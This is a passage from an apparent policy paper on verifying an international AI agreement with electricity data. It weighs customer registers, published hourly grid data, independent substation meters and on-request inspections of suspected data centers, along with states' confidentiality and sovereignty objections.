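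These rules protect confidentiality by limiting what outsiders see. EIA would publish only aggregate results, and ARI wants a third party to anonymize companies' data before publication. Inspectors need the individual entries, so a treaty would have to give inspectors confidential access to them. A register also depends on honest declarations, but it is still useful against a dishonest state because omitting a cluster leaves a gap between the listed customers' total load and the load at the substation.

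**Raw hourly data** are the easiest request to meet, since US and European operators already publish much of what an inspector would want. Other states may object that the data expose their factories' output or help an enemy choose targets. Ukraine restricted its own grid data for that reason. Releasing the data a few weeks late would reduce the military risk and barely hinder the inspector. To make later edits detectable, the state could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's readings, a short code that would no longer match the data if anyone altered them. This would not reveal readings that were false from the start.

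**Inspectors' own meters** are the only option on the list that gives them figures the state did not produce. A single independent instrument can call official figures into question. Wallace recounts that in October 2011 the US Embassy's air monitor in Beijing went off its scale while the city's official estimate was "slightly polluted". But the embassy and the city were measuring particles of different sizes, and the authorities had moved their monitoring sites to cleaner suburbs. A treaty would therefore have to specify what the meters measure and where, or the two sides could argue indefinitely about differences in their readings.

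A host state would worry that a foreign device could help an attacker map the grid or interfere with it. Baker and colleagues suggest mutually vetted devices for declared AI data centers, including power sensors to check the reported computing, but warn that this approach still has unsolved technical problems. Meters at substations would be simpler, because they need only record the flow of electricity and reveal nothing about models or code.

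**Inspection on request** is the most intrusive option. Wasil and colleagues expect objections over privacy and sovereignty, and think that a state's willingness to accept inspections will depend partly on how much it distrusts its rivals. Electricity data could reduce the number of visits. A yearly national test with a 5% false-alarm probability would wrongly prompt a request about once every 20 years in each country. Inspectors would need to check only whether a site contains AI chips, not what it computes.

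A state with something to hide could refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The same rule could apply to false electricity data, but it would need an exception for honest revisions. In China, these have been many times larger than the running example, so the state would have to explain each revision and keep the original readings for inspectors to examine.
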